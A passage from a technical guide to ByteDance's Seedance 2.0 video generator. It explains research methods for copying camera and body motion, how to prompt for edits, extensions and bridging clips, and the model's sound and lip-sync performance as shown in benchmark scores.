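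*CamCloneMaster* (Luo, Bai et al., 2025) points out that a copied camera path can't be more accurate than the estimate it is based on, and that estimates often fail when the camera moves in a complicated way or moving objects fill the picture. An estimated path also has no fixed scale, because a short movement through a small room can look the same as a long one through a large hall. Using the path in a scene of a different size may distort the geometry or make the movement look unnatural. A plain list of camera positions also can't represent a cut.

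OmniDirector solves some of these problems by turning the camera path into a video of its own:

1. A program finds the cuts in the reference and splits it into shots.
2. For every frame, another program estimates the camera's rotation *R* and translation *t*.
3. The system builds an empty room with grid lines on the floor and ceiling. Vertical lines form a kind of tunnel around the camera's path.
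4. It films this room along the estimated path. Each end of a grid line has a position *P* in the room, and its position relative to the camera is *P*′ = *RP* + *t*. Dividing by the distance ahead then gives the place in the picture: *x* = *f* · *X* / *Z*, where *X* is how far the point lies to the right, *Z* is how far ahead it is, and *f* is the focal length.
5. White frames mark the cuts.

The system sets *f* to 0.8 times the longer side of the picture, or 1,024 pixels for a picture 1,280 pixels wide. A point two units to the right and eight ahead appears 1,024 × 2 / 8 = 256 pixels from the centre. After the camera moves forward four units, the same point appears 512 pixels from the centre. The lines therefore spread outwards as the camera advances.

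The grid video contains no actors, furniture or lighting, so these can't leak into the new clip. This is consistent with OmniDirector's low leakage rate. The grid also makes training easier, because a program can produce one for almost any video. Liu and colleagues trained the system on 1.8 million videos from the internet.

The grid alone doesn't specify what should appear after a cut, so a language model adds a description of how the shots relate. Removing this part of the prompt lowered the share of cuts with both the right timing and transition type from 83.79% to 38.45%.

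### Feeding the whole video to the model

The other approach skips the estimate. CamCloneMaster uses the same autoencoder to compress the reference video and the new one, then splits both into tokens and joins them in one sequence. The new video's tokens start as noise, while the reference tokens are clean. The model's attention layers can then use the changes of view in the reference to produce similar changes in the new clip.

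To learn to copy the camera movement in a reference video without copying its content, the model needs pairs of videos with the same camera movement but different content. Such pairs are rare in the real world, so Luo and colleagues made them with the game software Unreal Engine. They placed ten cameras at each of 39,100 virtual locations and repeated each set of ten camera paths at four locations.

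In the CamCloneMaster paper's test on 1,000 videos, the system had an average rotation error of 1.49, compared with 1.62 for CamI2V, which received the exact camera path. CamCloneMaster did much worse in Zhang and colleagues' study of 50 professionally shot videos with complex camera movement, where viewers rated its camera fidelity 1.79 out of 5 and OmniTransfer's 4.19. This may be partly because CamCloneMaster was trained only on rendered scenes.

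Feeding in the whole video also gives the model access to everything it should leave out. OmniTransfer has three features that deal with this.

The first is the position codes. Zhang and colleagues noticed that Wan 2.1 and an earlier Seedance model could easily keep movement the same across two videos generated side by side, but not across two consecutive shots. To copy movement, OmniTransfer therefore places the reference beside the new video. In the earlier example grid of 31 frames and 54 columns, the new video would occupy columns 0 to 53 and the reference columns 54 to 107, in the same frames. To copy a person or a style, OmniTransfer places the reference after the new video in time, in frames 31 to 61.

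OmniTransfer also makes attention one-way. Reference tokens attend only to each other, while tokens of the new video attend to both:

attention output = softmax(*Q*ₙ[*K*ₙ; *K*ᵣ]ᵀ / √*d*) · [*V*ₙ; *V*ᵣ]

As in MAVIN's formula, attention compares *Q* with *K*. *V* is the information each token passes on. The letters *n* and *r* mark the new video and the reference, and the semicolon joins two lists. The researchers found that with two-way attention, the model often pasted parts of the reference into the new clip.

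One-way attention also takes less compute. If both videos have 50,000 tokens, full attention compares 10 billion pairs in every denoising step. One-way attention processes the reference only once, which leaves 5 billion pairs per step. In the researchers' test, the time per clip fell from 180 to 142 seconds.

Finally, a language model that accepts video analyses the reference and the task and passes on a summary of what to copy. In one case where the effect involved money, the full system generated money that suited the new scene rather than just copying patterns from the reference.

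Volunteers rated the system on 20 movement tasks as the researchers added these features. The score for matching the reference rose from 2.69 to 2.95 with the position codes, then to 3.13 with one-way attention and 3.36 with the language model.

Bian and colleagues, some of whom work at the same ByteDance lab, instead place every reference before the new video in time, whatever the user wants to copy, and keep attention two-way. They also leave the original model unchanged to protect its abilities, and train a second network beside it to process the reference. Both groups agree that the two videos should not share position codes, because the model would then treat each point in one as matching the same point in the other.

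In a dance test, following a pose skeleton copied the movement slightly more closely, while using the whole reference video preserved the character better. Wan-Animate, which follows poses, scored 3.71 for copying the movement and 3.53 for keeping the image consistent. OmniTransfer, which uses the whole video, scored 3.62 and 3.88.

### Kling's approach and what the failures suggest about Seedance

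Kuaishou has published more about its model than ByteDance has about Seedance 2.0. The *Kling-Omni Technical Report* (Kling Team, 2025) covers Kling O1, one of the models in ByteDance's motion comparison. A language model first rewrites the user's request, and the generator then processes text and visual tokens together in a shared space. The report lists transferring body and camera movement among the model's functions but gives no scores for either. In ByteDance's test, Kling O1 scored 1.68 for matching the reference movement, so a shared space alone is not enough to copy motion well.

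The report describes one-way attention only for the stage that enlarges the finished video. In that stage, as in OmniTransfer, reference tokens attend only to each other, and the system can reuse the results from one step to the next.

*SemCam* (2026) does the opposite task, keeping a video's scene and action but changing the camera movement. Its model takes the whole reference video as input, along with a separate label for the new camera movement that adjusts the network's layers. The researchers trained it on pairs of videos of the same action with different camera movements, so it could learn to ignore the original camera movement.

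Seedance 2.0's failures look more like those of a system that receives the whole video. The model leaked content from the reference in about a fifth of the shots, and an empty grid or a stick figure could not have passed on the original set. Whole-video systems can also miss the cuts, as CamCloneMaster did. The names Zhuowei Chen, Qian He and Fulong Ye appear on both the OmniTransfer paper and Seedance 2.0's contributor list. But Zhang and colleagues describe their work as purely academic, and none of this proves that the two systems share a design.

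If Seedance 2.0 reads the whole video, users can reduce the unwanted content that carries over by keeping the reference plain. For a camera path, they could film the movement in a nearly empty room or render it in a 3D program with plain grey shapes. For a dance, they could use an undecorated animated figure against a blank wall. OmniDirector could follow ordinary footage and even outline drawings without further training, so a plain reference can contain enough information about the camera. Whether this works as well in Seedance 2.0 is untested, but users could check cheaply with a short clip.

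## Replacing a character in a clip and extending a clip

Seedance 2.0 can also change an uploaded video or add footage before or after it. The API has no separate setting for these tasks. According to Venice's *Seedance 2.0 与 2.5* ("Seedance 2.0 and 2.5"), a guide from a company that hosts the model, the wording of the prompt determines the task:

| Task | How the prompt begins | Result |
|---|---|---|
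| Reference | "Refer to", then the feature to copy | A new clip that borrows something from the video |
| Edit | "Strictly edit", then the video and the change | The same clip with something changed |
| Extension | "Extend", then the video and the new action | New footage after the video, or before it if the prompt adds "backward" |
| Joining | The first video, a transition, then "followed by" and the second | Footage that connects the two |

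The model can perform the wrong task if the prompt opens with the wrong words. If a user wants to extend a clip but starts with "Refer to", the model makes a new clip that resembles the old one. "Generate a video based on" is ambiguous and may also produce a new clip when the user wanted an edit.

### Swapping a character step by step

Suppose the music-box clip is finished, but the client now wants a woman to repair the box. Generating the clip again would probably also change the Customer, the shop and the timing, which an edit should preserve.

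1. **Trim the source clip.** The user should trim the source to a whole number of seconds from 4 to 15 and request the same length for the result. Venice offers automatic matching of the length only for Seedance 2.5.
2. **Choose a picture of the new character.** The Repairman appears in a wide shot, two medium shots and a close-up of his hands. The picture should therefore show the woman's hands and sleeves as well as her face.
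3. **Describe the change.** The prompt names the old character, the new one and the picture to use. It also gives the number of new characters, so that the model doesn't add a second one.
4. **List what has to stay.** This includes the other people, the setting, the camera work and the order of events.
5. **Compare the result with the source,** shot by shot.

The BytePlus guide on fal has a template for this kind of edit in Seedance 2.5. In its example, a white desk lamp replaces a yellow one and takes over all its movements, including the moments when a hand covers it. A similar prompt for the music-box clip, untested here, would be:

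> Strictly edit @Video1. Replace only the Repairman with the woman in @Image1. Use her face, white hair and blue overalls, but not the image's background. She makes each of his movements at the same moment and in the same place. There is only one repairer in every shot. Keep the Customer, the music box, the shop, the camera movements and the cuts unchanged.

The sentence about movements matters most in the close-up, where the new character's hands have to turn the key three times. Without it, the clip could show the woman standing beside the box while the key turns on its own.

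Some things around her still have to change. If she is narrower than the Repairman, the model has to generate the part of the wall that he was hiding. Her shadow will also have a different shape. Another example in the guide allows for such effects. It changes the colour of the light on one wall but lets a person's skin reflect the new light.

The Repairman says, "It only needed winding", in a voice that won't suit the new character. ByteDance's technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, says that none of the models it compared could edit a video's sound, so the user would have to replace the line in another program.

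The upload rules on faces also apply to the source video. Venice's public API doesn't support any media showing people, and Venice directs users to its own app instead. Swapping one animated character for another is less likely to trigger a filter.

### How well the edits work

Editing is the reference task in which Seedance 2.0's rivals come closest to it. These scores come from the detailed table on editing, continuation and extension in *Seedance 2.0*:

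| Model | Task following (1–3) | Reference alignment (1–5) | Editing consistency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 2.20 | 3.79 | 3.75 |
| Kling O1 | 2.29 | 3.03 | 2.78 |
| Kling 3 Omni | 2.24 | 2.71 | 3.09 |
| Vidu Q2 Pro | 2.02 | 2.58 | 2.22 |

Seedance 2.0 was much better than Kling O1 at matching the reference and preserving the rest of the video, but slightly worse at making the right kind of edit. In the music-box clip, the new repairer should therefore look more like her picture and the Customer should change less than with Kling O1, but the swap itself is no more likely to happen.

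If raters scored task-following in whole marks from 1 to 3, an average of 2.20 means that at least 40% of the edits fell short of full marks.

A model might score well on consistency by ignoring an edit and returning the original clip, since that preserves everything. ByteDance doesn't say how it scored such clips. They can't explain Seedance's whole lead, though, because Seedance also had the highest alignment score, and an unchanged clip wouldn't match a picture of a new character.

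In the summary table for all reference tasks, Seedance 2.0 scores 3.54 for consistency and Kling 3 Omni scores 3.37, a lead of 0.17 points instead of the 0.66 in the detailed table. ByteDance doesn't explain the difference, but the summary probably also includes the scores for preserving the first frame in motion-reference tasks, where Kling 3 Omni was far ahead. If editing counts for four fifths of the average and first frames for one fifth, the result is within 0.04 points of the summary score for each of the four models. The detailed table is the better guide for someone who only wants to edit a video.

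### Ignored edits and unwanted changes

ByteDance's raters found that every model they tested sometimes failed to make the edit and sometimes changed other parts of the video that should have stayed the same.

Seedance may ignore the edit and leave the Repairman in every shot, or it may replace him with the woman in the first three shots but bring him back in the last, which is easier to miss. Before trying again, the user can check that the prompt starts with the wording for an edit and that the description fits only one person. For example, "Replace the man" is unclear in a scene with several men.

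Unwanted changes can be small. The Customer's raincoat may turn from yellow to orange, the pattern on the box may change, or a cut may come half a second late. Playing the two clips side by side makes these differences easier to see.

Such changes may occur partly because the user can't mark the area to edit. Conventional editing software has masks, which protect everything outside a selected area. Scenario's *Seedance 2.5* (2026) notes that even the newer model has no mask or region input, so the user has to rely on the prompt to distinguish the new character from everything that should stay the same.

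Users can repair some of the damage with shots from the original clip. The Repairman doesn't appear in the close-up of the Customer's smile, so if the cuts still fall at the same times, the user can use an editing program to restore the original shot. In a shot with a still camera, the user can also lay the edited picture over the original and keep only the area around the new character.

### Other edits and how many to make at once

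The same method works for objects, weather and scenery. Venice gives prompt patterns for adding, removing and replacing elements, such as putting snacks on a counter, taking a red car out of a street and replacing a perfume with a face cream from a picture. When adding an object, the prompt should specify where and when it appears, because the source video has no old object for it to follow.

Removing an object can be hard because the model may have to fill in something the clip never shows. If a red car hides a shop door for the whole shot, the model has to invent the door, but if the car drives past, the frames before and after show the door.

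Luma AI's *Advanced Seedance 2.0 Workflows* recommends one major change per generation and warns that many simultaneous edits can reduce control. ByteDance's raters found that Seedance 2.0 handled long instructions and multiple edits better than its rivals, but a model can be better than Kling or Vidu at complicated edits and still be unreliable at them. ByteDance's launch announcement says complex editing effects still need work.

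When the user makes the changes one at a time, however, each edit starts from the previous result, so three edits give the model three chances to alter the Customer's face. It makes sense to combine changes that depend on each other, such as rain outside the window and wet clothes, and to make unrelated changes separately. Keeping every version lets the user go back if an edit does damage.

### Continuation, extension and the rider in orange

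ByteDance distinguishes continuing a video, which carries on the plot in new shots, from extending it, which lengthens the footage seamlessly. A forward extension starts from the last frame, and a backward extension ends at the first.

Small changes in a person's position where the two clips join look like a jump in a seamless extension. A continuation can hide them by beginning with a cut to another angle or place.

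ByteDance demonstrates the function in its launch announcement with a prompt about a rider dressed in orange. The prompt begins with "Extend the video length" and then describes the new footage:

1. The camera follows the man on his brown horse as he speeds up and gallops to a tree with orange flowers.
2. He breaks off two blossoms, and other riders enter the picture one after another.
3. The camera moves in as he dismounts, then quickly circles him.
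4. He walks towards a woman in white on a white horse and gives her the flowers.
5. The prompt ends with the style: a 3D shadow-puppet look based on classical Chinese paintings of ladies, cheerful folk music, and mainly black, white and orange.

The prompt repeats the colours of the man's clothes and his horse, which helps to identify him once other riders arrive. It also repeats the style, so the new part is less likely to drift towards an ordinary 3D cartoon.

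The prompt also doesn't specify the number of riders, so the model could add two or ten. It omits the man's position in the last frame of the source, although the join depends on it. It also includes a lot of action for one clip. At two seconds each, galloping, picking flowers, the riders' arrival, dismounting, the circling camera, walking and giving the flowers would take about 14 seconds.

ByteDance calls this an extension, but it adds a new episode, so it is closer to a continuation. ByteDance also chose this demonstration. The Decoder's *Bytedance shows impressive progress in AI video with Seedance 2.0* describes the early demo videos as almost certainly cherry-picked, so the scores are a better guide to typical results.

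### Why continuation scores well and extension doesn't

*Seedance 2.0* gives these results:

| Task | Measure | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Task following (1–3) | 2.88 | – |
| Continuation | Reference alignment (1–5) | 3.18 | – |
| Extension | Task following (1–3) | 1.93 | 2.78 |
| Extension | Full marks for task following | 31.82% | 88.89% |
| Extension | Reference alignment (1–5) | 3.28 | 3.44 |

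None of the rivals ByteDance tested offered continuation, so there is no rival score to compare with Seedance's 2.88. That is still high on a three-point scale. If raters gave only whole marks, between 88% and 94% of the continuations got full marks.

Extension is Seedance 2.0's weakest reference task. Under the same assumption, about 39% of its extensions got the lowest mark, compared with 11% for Veo 3.1. Veo's percentages could come from as few as nine clips, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

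Veo 3.1 and Seedance 2.0 did slightly different jobs. Veo extends only videos it made itself, while Seedance accepts any uploaded video and can combine the extension with a picture of a subject. A model's own clips already have the light, movement and detail it normally produces, but with an uploaded video it may also have to imitate the heavy grain of an old camera or the shake of a handheld phone. ByteDance doesn't give a separate score for Seedance extending its own clips, which would be a fairer comparison.

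The harder task may not fully explain the results. The two models were only 0.16 points apart on a five-point scale for matching the source, but 0.85 apart on a three-point scale for doing the task. If unfamiliar footage were the main problem, the gap in matching would probably be larger. Seedance may often produce footage that resembles the source without joining onto it, for example by starting with a cut, but ByteDance doesn't describe the failed extensions.

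On this evidence, Veo is the better choice for lengthening a single Veo clip without a visible join, but it can't extend footage from a phone or another model. A Seedance user who doesn't need an unbroken shot is better off planning a cut at the join and asking for new shots.

### Writing an extension prompt

A prompt for a forward extension should first describe the end of the source clip and then the new action. The guide on fal recommends describing the subject's pose and direction, the position of objects, the background, the camera and the light. Luma AI adds the number of seconds to this list.

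The clip length setting covers only the new part, according to SJinn's *The Ultimate Guide to Seedance 2.0*. A user who wants to add five seconds to a ten-second video should choose five, not 15.

A backward extension needs the opposite order, with the new action first and the opening of the source last. According to the guide, a vague phrase such as "then connect to the source video" can make later characters or effects appear too early.

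In the music-box story, a five-second backward extension could restore the Customer's entrance, which didn't fit into the shot list:

> Extend @Video1 backward. The Repairman stands alone at the right of the counter. The door opens, and the Customer enters with the music box and walks to the left of the counter. At the end, she faces right and he faces left, exactly as in the first frame of @Video1. Match its wide view, still camera and warm lamplight. There is only one Customer and one Repairman.

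Providers return the result in different forms. Venice returns only the new footage by default, so the user has to join it to the source clip in an editing program. To get both in one file, the user has to ask in the prompt for the source to appear at the beginning or, for a backward extension, at the end. WaveSpeed's *Bytedance Seedance 2.0 Video Extend* describes a service that preserves the original sound and generates new sound only for the added segment.

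You can also continue a clip by using its last frame as the first frame of a new one, as described earlier. This sets the picture at the join but not the movement, because a still can't show how fast the rider is going or whether his arm is rising or falling. This method also can't be combined with references. An extension gives the model the whole source video, so the model can in principle match the speed too.

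### Building a one-minute story

A minute of video requires at least four clips from Seedance 2.0, with three joins between them. If each attempt had the same chance of full marks as in ByteDance's test, all three joins would succeed on the first attempt about 3% of the time with seamless extensions, and between 68% and 83% of the time with continuations. Users can repeat a failed attempt before going on, but three good extensions would still take nine or ten attempts on average.

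The music-box story could fill a minute like this:

| Part | Time | Method | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–15 s | New clip from a shot list | The Repairman gets the music box to play |
| 2 | 15–30 s | Continuation of part 1 | The Customer carries the box home through the rain |
| 3 | 30–45 s | Bridge between parts 2 and 4 | She enters a house, climbs the stairs and takes off her coat |
| 4 | 45–60 s | New clip from a shot list | She gives the box to her grandmother at a kitchen table |

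The user makes part 3 last, because the model needs to know both what comes before it and what comes after.

Part 2 begins with a cut from the shop to the street, so the Customer doesn't have to be in the same position on both sides of the join. The prompt could begin:

> Extend @Video1 with new shots. Cut to the street outside at dusk. The Customer in @Image1 walks to the right through the rain, holding the music box under her yellow raincoat. Keep her face, hair and coat the same as in @Video1. There is only one Customer, and the Repairman stays in the shop.

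The last sentence matters because both characters are in the final shot of part 1, and the model could otherwise show the Repairman going out into the rain with her.

### Bridging two uploaded clips

A user can upload two videos and ask Seedance 2.0 to generate the footage between them. SJinn words the request as "add a scene between @Video1 and @Video2", followed by a description of the scene.

Parts 2 and 4 total 30 seconds, twice what Seedance 2.0 accepts. The user can instead upload the last five seconds of part 2 and the first five seconds of part 4, since the bridge only has to match those. Venice lists only videos and text as inputs for this task, so both excerpts should show the Customer clearly.

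The prompt should explain how one picture turns into the other:

> @Video1 + the Customer reaches a green front door and steps inside. She climbs a narrow staircase, hangs up her wet raincoat and carries the music box into the kitchen + followed by @Video2. The sound of the rain fades when the door closes.

This bridge relies on ordinary action, but a more elaborate one can use a matching shape. In an example for Seedance 2.5 on fal, a red umbrella moves towards the camera until it fills the picture, and its round edge becomes the metal ring of a gallery skylight. The prompt specifies what starts the transition, how the camera moves, what changes into what, and how the second scene begins.

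The result may not contain both source videos in full. According to Venice, the model trims them where they meet the new footage, and one of Venice's sample requests includes 12 seconds of source video but sets the length of the result to five seconds. The BytePlus guide also warns that the source footage may not be preserved pixel for pixel. It is safer to use the original files for parts 2 and 4, extract only the new footage from the bridge and place it between them.

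Some stories don't need a bridge. A plain cut from the wet street to the kitchen is normal in films, and viewers will understand that the woman has arrived.

### How faults build up from join to join

ByteDance's raters found missing subjects, doubled subjects and colour changes in continuations. These faults become more serious when a clip is extended repeatedly, because each new part uses the previous one as its source.

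Changes that build up over several continuations are easiest to see in colour. If each continuation is 3% redder than its source, viewers may not notice the change at a single join, but after three joins the picture is about 9% redder than at the start. The user should therefore compare each part with the first one as well as with the one before it. A shift is best corrected in an editing program before the clip is used as the source for the next part, which would otherwise start from the wrong colours.

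If the Repairman disappears during part 1, he may stay missing in part 2 because the source for part 2 may not show him at all. A duplicated character can also carry over, because the source now shows two women in yellow raincoats. If the error appears near the end of a clip, the user can trim the bad seconds and continue from the last good moment. If it appears earlier, regenerating the clip is usually simpler.

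The 15-second limit makes this worse. Once parts 1 and 2 form a 30-second video, the user can't upload all of it as the source for part 3. If the user uploads only part 2, the model has no information about a ring that the Customer wore in part 1, unless the ring also appears in part 2.

Subject references can supply this information. Seedance 2.0 accepts a subject image with both continuation and extension, so the user can attach the same pictures of the Customer to each request instead of relying on her latest appearance. It also helps to end each part with all the important characters in view, well lit and not overlapping.

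The BytePlus guide says an extension made with Seedance 2.5 may also differ slightly in volume from its source clip. If the story has continuous music, the user can lay one track under the finished video.

### What Seedance 2.5 changes

Seedance 2.5's 30-second clips reduce the number of joins in a one-minute story from three to one, and in a three-minute story from 11 to five. If the chance of a perfect extension were still 31.82%, a one-minute story would be seamless on the first attempt about 32% of the time instead of 3%.

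ByteDance also promotes extending a clip repeatedly, which it says can produce videos of several minutes with consistent characters, settings and pacing. In its example, a boy with a football runs through an underground train and out onto the platform when the doors open. A man chases him into the street, catches him, calms down and pats him on the head. The prompt asks for another 30 seconds with the same characters, scene, style and sound effects.

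The example would test a model's memory well, because the two characters have to stay the same while the setting changes from a train to a platform and then to a street. But it extends the video only once, so it doesn't show how the characters look after five or six extensions.

Scenario notes that a request can include at most 30 seconds of reference video in total, so even with repeated extension, the model can't receive a whole two-minute story when it makes the next part. A character who left after the first 30 seconds needs a reference image to return with the same face. Faults can therefore still build up, although there are fewer joins where new ones can appear.

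Scenario recommends matching the pose, movement and light where the extension joins the original clip. Its sample prompt continues an animated fight immediately after the last frame. An orc charges, and a boy who had frozen in shock plants his back foot and raises his sword. His movement follows from his previous state, which gives the model a natural way to continue the action.

The editing controls have become more precise. Users can limit a change to part of a clip, such as seconds 4 to 7, and can edit speech, music or sound effects separately. In one of ByteDance's examples, the prompt changes only the camera movement in a breakfast scene, in four timed stages, while the people and actions stay the same. The guide on fal recommends source videos under 20 seconds and no more than five reference images for an edit, although the model accepts more.

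An edited clip automatically keeps the aspect ratio and approximate length of its source. The length can differ by up to 0.3 seconds, or about seven frames at 24 frames per second, which could be enough to put the original soundtrack visibly out of sync with a speaker's lips.

There are few measurements of these improvements. ByteDance's launch announcement for Seedance 2.5 gives no scores for editing, continuation or extension, so they can't be compared with Seedance 2.0's scores of 2.20, 2.88 and 1.93. *ProxyGenBench* (2026) runs both versions with the same prompts and references, but it tests how well models follow a guide video, and its standard clips are 15 seconds long. The number of joins has certainly fallen, but whether each join is better has not been measured.

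## Adding sound effects, speech and lip sync

Every Seedance 2.0 clip comes with a soundtrack unless the user turns the sound off. The soundtrack can combine music, background noise, effects and voices, which the model chooses if the user doesn't specify them in the prompt.

### What the model adds unasked

One of ByteDance's sample prompts describes a girl who hangs up laundry and then shakes out another piece of clothing. The prompt doesn't mention sound, so the flap of the cloth, any birdsong and any music are up to the model.

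The model probably adds music often, because some of the sample prompts rule it out. One asks for an ASMR video, with quiet close-up sounds meant to relax the listener, in which hands scratch frosted glass, rub plush fabric and pinch bubble wrap with "no background music". The sword-fight prompt allows only the sound of rain until the thunder.

The model may also invent speech. The rating rules in *Seedance 1.5 pro* allow a model to add dialogue to a story without losing marks, as long as the dialogue suits what the user wanted. A user who wants silent characters should therefore write "Nobody speaks."

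When the service delivers stereo, a sound can come from the left or right. ByteDance also advertises "multi-track parallel output" of music, effects and voices, but doesn't say that users receive the tracks separately. If the tracks arrive mixed together, turning down the music also turns down the speech. It is safer to ask for no music and add it later in an editing program.

### Writing sound into the prompt

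Speech needs the most detail:

| Detail | Example | What the model may do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | "The Repairman says" | Give the line to the Customer |
| Exact words | "It only needed winding." | Make up a line |
| Language | "in Spanish" | Use the language of the prompt |
| Accent | "with a Scottish accent" | Choose a different accent in each clip |
| Tone | "quietly, trying not to laugh" | Read the line flatly |
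| Effects | "The key clicks three times" | Leave out the clicks |
| Silence | "Nobody speaks after this line. No music." | Add a reply or a tune |

The prompt also has to distinguish a narrator from a character. In the prompt for ByteDance's cola advertisement, the slogan appears in quotation marks after the word "voiceover", which marks it as narration rather than a line for the cowboy on screen.

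An unofficial website's prompt guide recommends descriptive words for sound effects, such as "muffled" for music behind a closed door or "metallic clink" for swords. The guide includes no test results, but such words do narrow the range of possible sounds. "Boots on gravel" is more specific than "footsteps" because it identifies both the shoe and the surface.

### Using an audio file

A recording of a man reading a letter contains his voice, his words, his pace and the noise of the room. A template for Seedance 2.5 from Atlas Cloud, a company that hosts the model, has the user choose between voice, dialogue, ambience and music for each file. The same choice makes sense in 2.0. These untested prompts show the difference:

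| What to take from the file | Prompt |
|---|---|
| The music | "Play @Audio1 as background music." |
| Only the rhythm | "Cut on the beats of @Audio1, but do not play it." |
| The voice, with new words | "The Repairman has the voice in @Audio1. He says, 'It only needed winding.' Do not use the words in the recording." |
| The voice and the words | "The Repairman speaks the words in @Audio1, with matching lip movements." |

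*Seedance 2.0*, ByteDance's technical report, describes the matching of movement to musical beats as strong but has no separate score for it.

Users have to describe or supply a voice because ByteDance suspended the feature that generated one from a photo of a face. BestHub's *Mastering Seedance 2.0* includes a prompt for a speaker at a desk, which takes the voice and manner of speaking from a recording and a sincere expression from an image. According to the guide, sound and picture matched in the resulting 12-second clip. One example doesn't show how often the method works, however, and ByteDance's own scores for combining an image with a recording were low.

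A video can also supply a voice, and another sample from Atlas Cloud uses a video only for its tone of voice. ByteDance says that adding a separate voice recording isn't supported if the video already provides both the person's looks and voice.

For a series of clips, the user can extract a character's speech from the first clip and upload it with each later request. The line "It only needed winding" is shorter than the two-second minimum, so the Repairman needs a longer line in the first clip.

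### A conversation between two people

The following prompt, also untested, is for an eight-second clip of the Customer and the Repairman:

> Medium shot of both people, still camera. The Customer stands on the left and the Repairman on the right. Both speak English.
>
> 0–3 s: The Customer asks quietly, "Can you fix it?" The Repairman listens with his mouth closed.
>
> 3–6 s: The Repairman answers in a dry, friendly voice, "It only needed winding." The Customer listens with her mouth closed.
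>
> 6–8 s: Nobody speaks. The music box plays, with no other music.

The most likely fault is that the wrong character's mouth moves. The Customer may mouth the Repairman's answer, or both may appear to speak at once. ByteDance lists lip-sync errors in scenes with several speakers among the model's remaining faults.

The scores suggest that wrong content is at least as common as poor sync. In text-to-video, Chinese dialogue between several people scored 3.86 out of 5 for sync, slightly above the model's overall 3.75, but only 3.29 for following the prompt. A voice may therefore match the lips but speak the wrong line. With a starting image, however, Chinese conversation scored higher for following the prompt (4.08) than for sync (3.42).

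Other models have similar trouble. *MTAVG-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,880 conversation videos made with Veo 3.1, Sora 2 and Wan 2.5. Lip-sync errors were the most common fault, followed by bad turn-taking, such as people interrupting each other or skipping a turn, and then by lines that didn't match their speaker. The dataset excludes videos without obvious errors, so it shows which faults are most common but not how often a conversation fails.

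The simplest solution is to film each line as a close-up of its speaker. With only one face on screen, the listener's mouth can't move at the wrong time. Cutout.Pro's *Seedance 2.0 Audio Guide* also recommends short lines spoken by a single character, based on one user's tests.

### Speech in six languages

ByteDance tested speech in six languages besides Chinese, using a prompt and a starting image. All scores are out of 5:

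| Language | Sound quality | Sync | Following the prompt | Seedance 1.5 pro, following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.00 | 3.93 | 4.20 | 3.40 |
| Spanish | 4.14 | 4.14 | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| Japanese | 4.00 | 3.63 | 3.13 | 3.63 |
| Korean | 3.75 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.50 |
| Indonesian | 3.71 | 3.71 | 4.14 | 3.00 |
| Portuguese | 3.50 | 3.63 | 3.63 | 4.00 |

Seedance 2.0 had better sound and sync than the older 1.5 pro in all six languages, but 1.5 pro followed the prompt better in Japanese, Korean and Portuguese. ByteDance doesn't explain why. The averages for these three languages probably come from eight clips each, so the Korean gap could be one point on one clip. The Japanese gap would be four points across the eight clips and the Portuguese gap three, which is still weak evidence that the model got worse at following prompts.

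A clip with a pleasant voice and well-timed lips may still use a different language or different words from those in the prompt. Someone who speaks Japanese should check a Japanese line before the clip is published. For an important line, it may be worth trying both versions of the model.

Cutout.Pro ranks Mandarin first for lip sync and English second, and reports that Japanese and Korean sometimes drift in longer phrases. ByteDance's sync scores are consistent with this drift, but they are lower for Chinese conversation than for English. Cutout.Pro also recommends recording a voice reference in the same language as the written line.

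### Where "eight or more languages" comes from

The unofficial prompt guide also claims lip sync in "8+ languages", but ByteDance gives no number in its launch announcement or technical report. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* mentions only "multiple languages".

The technical report names seven languages if Mandarin is added to the six in the table, or eight if Cantonese is counted separately. The number may have come from this count, but that is a guess. ByteDance's text-to-video test also has a category called "minority languages", probably a literal translation of a Chinese term for foreign languages other than English. Seedance 2.0 scored 3.88 for sync in this category, but ByteDance doesn't list which languages it tested.

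Runware, another company that hosts the model, similarly advertises video in "10+ languages" on its page for the newer model, *Seedance 2.5*. For a language outside the table, a short test clip is better evidence than either number.

### Strong effects and weak voices

In text-to-video, Seedance 2.0 scored 3.63 for sound quality, 3.75 for sync and 3.56 for following the prompt's instructions about sound. These were the highest scores in the comparison, but they vary by type of sound:

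| Type of sound | Quality | Sync | Following the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background sound | 3.78 | 3.56 | 3.89 |
| Animal sounds | 3.57 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| Musical instruments | 3.68 | 3.63 | 3.89 |
| Singing and rap | 3.71 | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Objects touching or colliding | 3.76 | 3.82 | 3.29 |
| Off-screen voices | 3.29 | 2.86 | 3.14 |
| Chinese dialects and accents | 2.82 | 3.64 | 2.91 |

Sound effects are fairly reliable. Object sounds usually occur at the right moment, but they are more likely than background noise to differ from the request or be missing. A user who asks for three clicks of a key, for example, may want to check that the video has all three.

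Off-screen voices have the lowest sync score of all 17 types of sound, level with Seedance 1.5 pro's score. The score may be low because someone on screen mouths the narrator's words. With a starting image, off-screen voices scored 3.75, perhaps because the image determines who is visible. Both averages probably come from only seven or eight clips. A user can avoid the problem by showing no faces during the narration or by recording the narrator separately.

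Seedance 2.0 scored 2.91 for following Chinese dialects, which is below the usability mark of 3 but above the 1.86 of the next-best models. ByteDance still describes the model's Sichuanese, Northeastern Mandarin and Cantonese as accurate. Those are common dialects, and rarer ones may have lowered the average. The score was 3.31 when the model was given a starting image.

ByteDance also reports occasional distortion and noise. In text-to-video, 6.25% of clips scored below 3 for sound quality, though a low score can also reflect other faults, such as an unnatural voice. For following the prompt, 16.07% scored below 3, so missing or incorrect sounds are a more common reason to reject a clip than poor sound quality.

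A user can easily replace distorted rain sounds in an editing program, but replacing distorted speech is harder because the new recording has to fit the existing lip movements. Seedance 2.0 can't edit a clip's sound, so the user may have to generate the whole clip again.

### How researchers measure lip sync

For ByteDance's sync score, the raters of Seedance 1.5 pro checked lip sync, whether sound effects coincided with events on screen, and whether important actions made a sound at all.

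Academic papers often use a program called SyncNet instead. It compares mouth movements with the speech, shifting the sound earlier or later to find the best match. According to *Seeing Voices* (2025), SyncNet outputs this shift in frames, along with a confidence score. At 25 frames per second, a shift of two frames means the sound is 0.08 seconds early or late.

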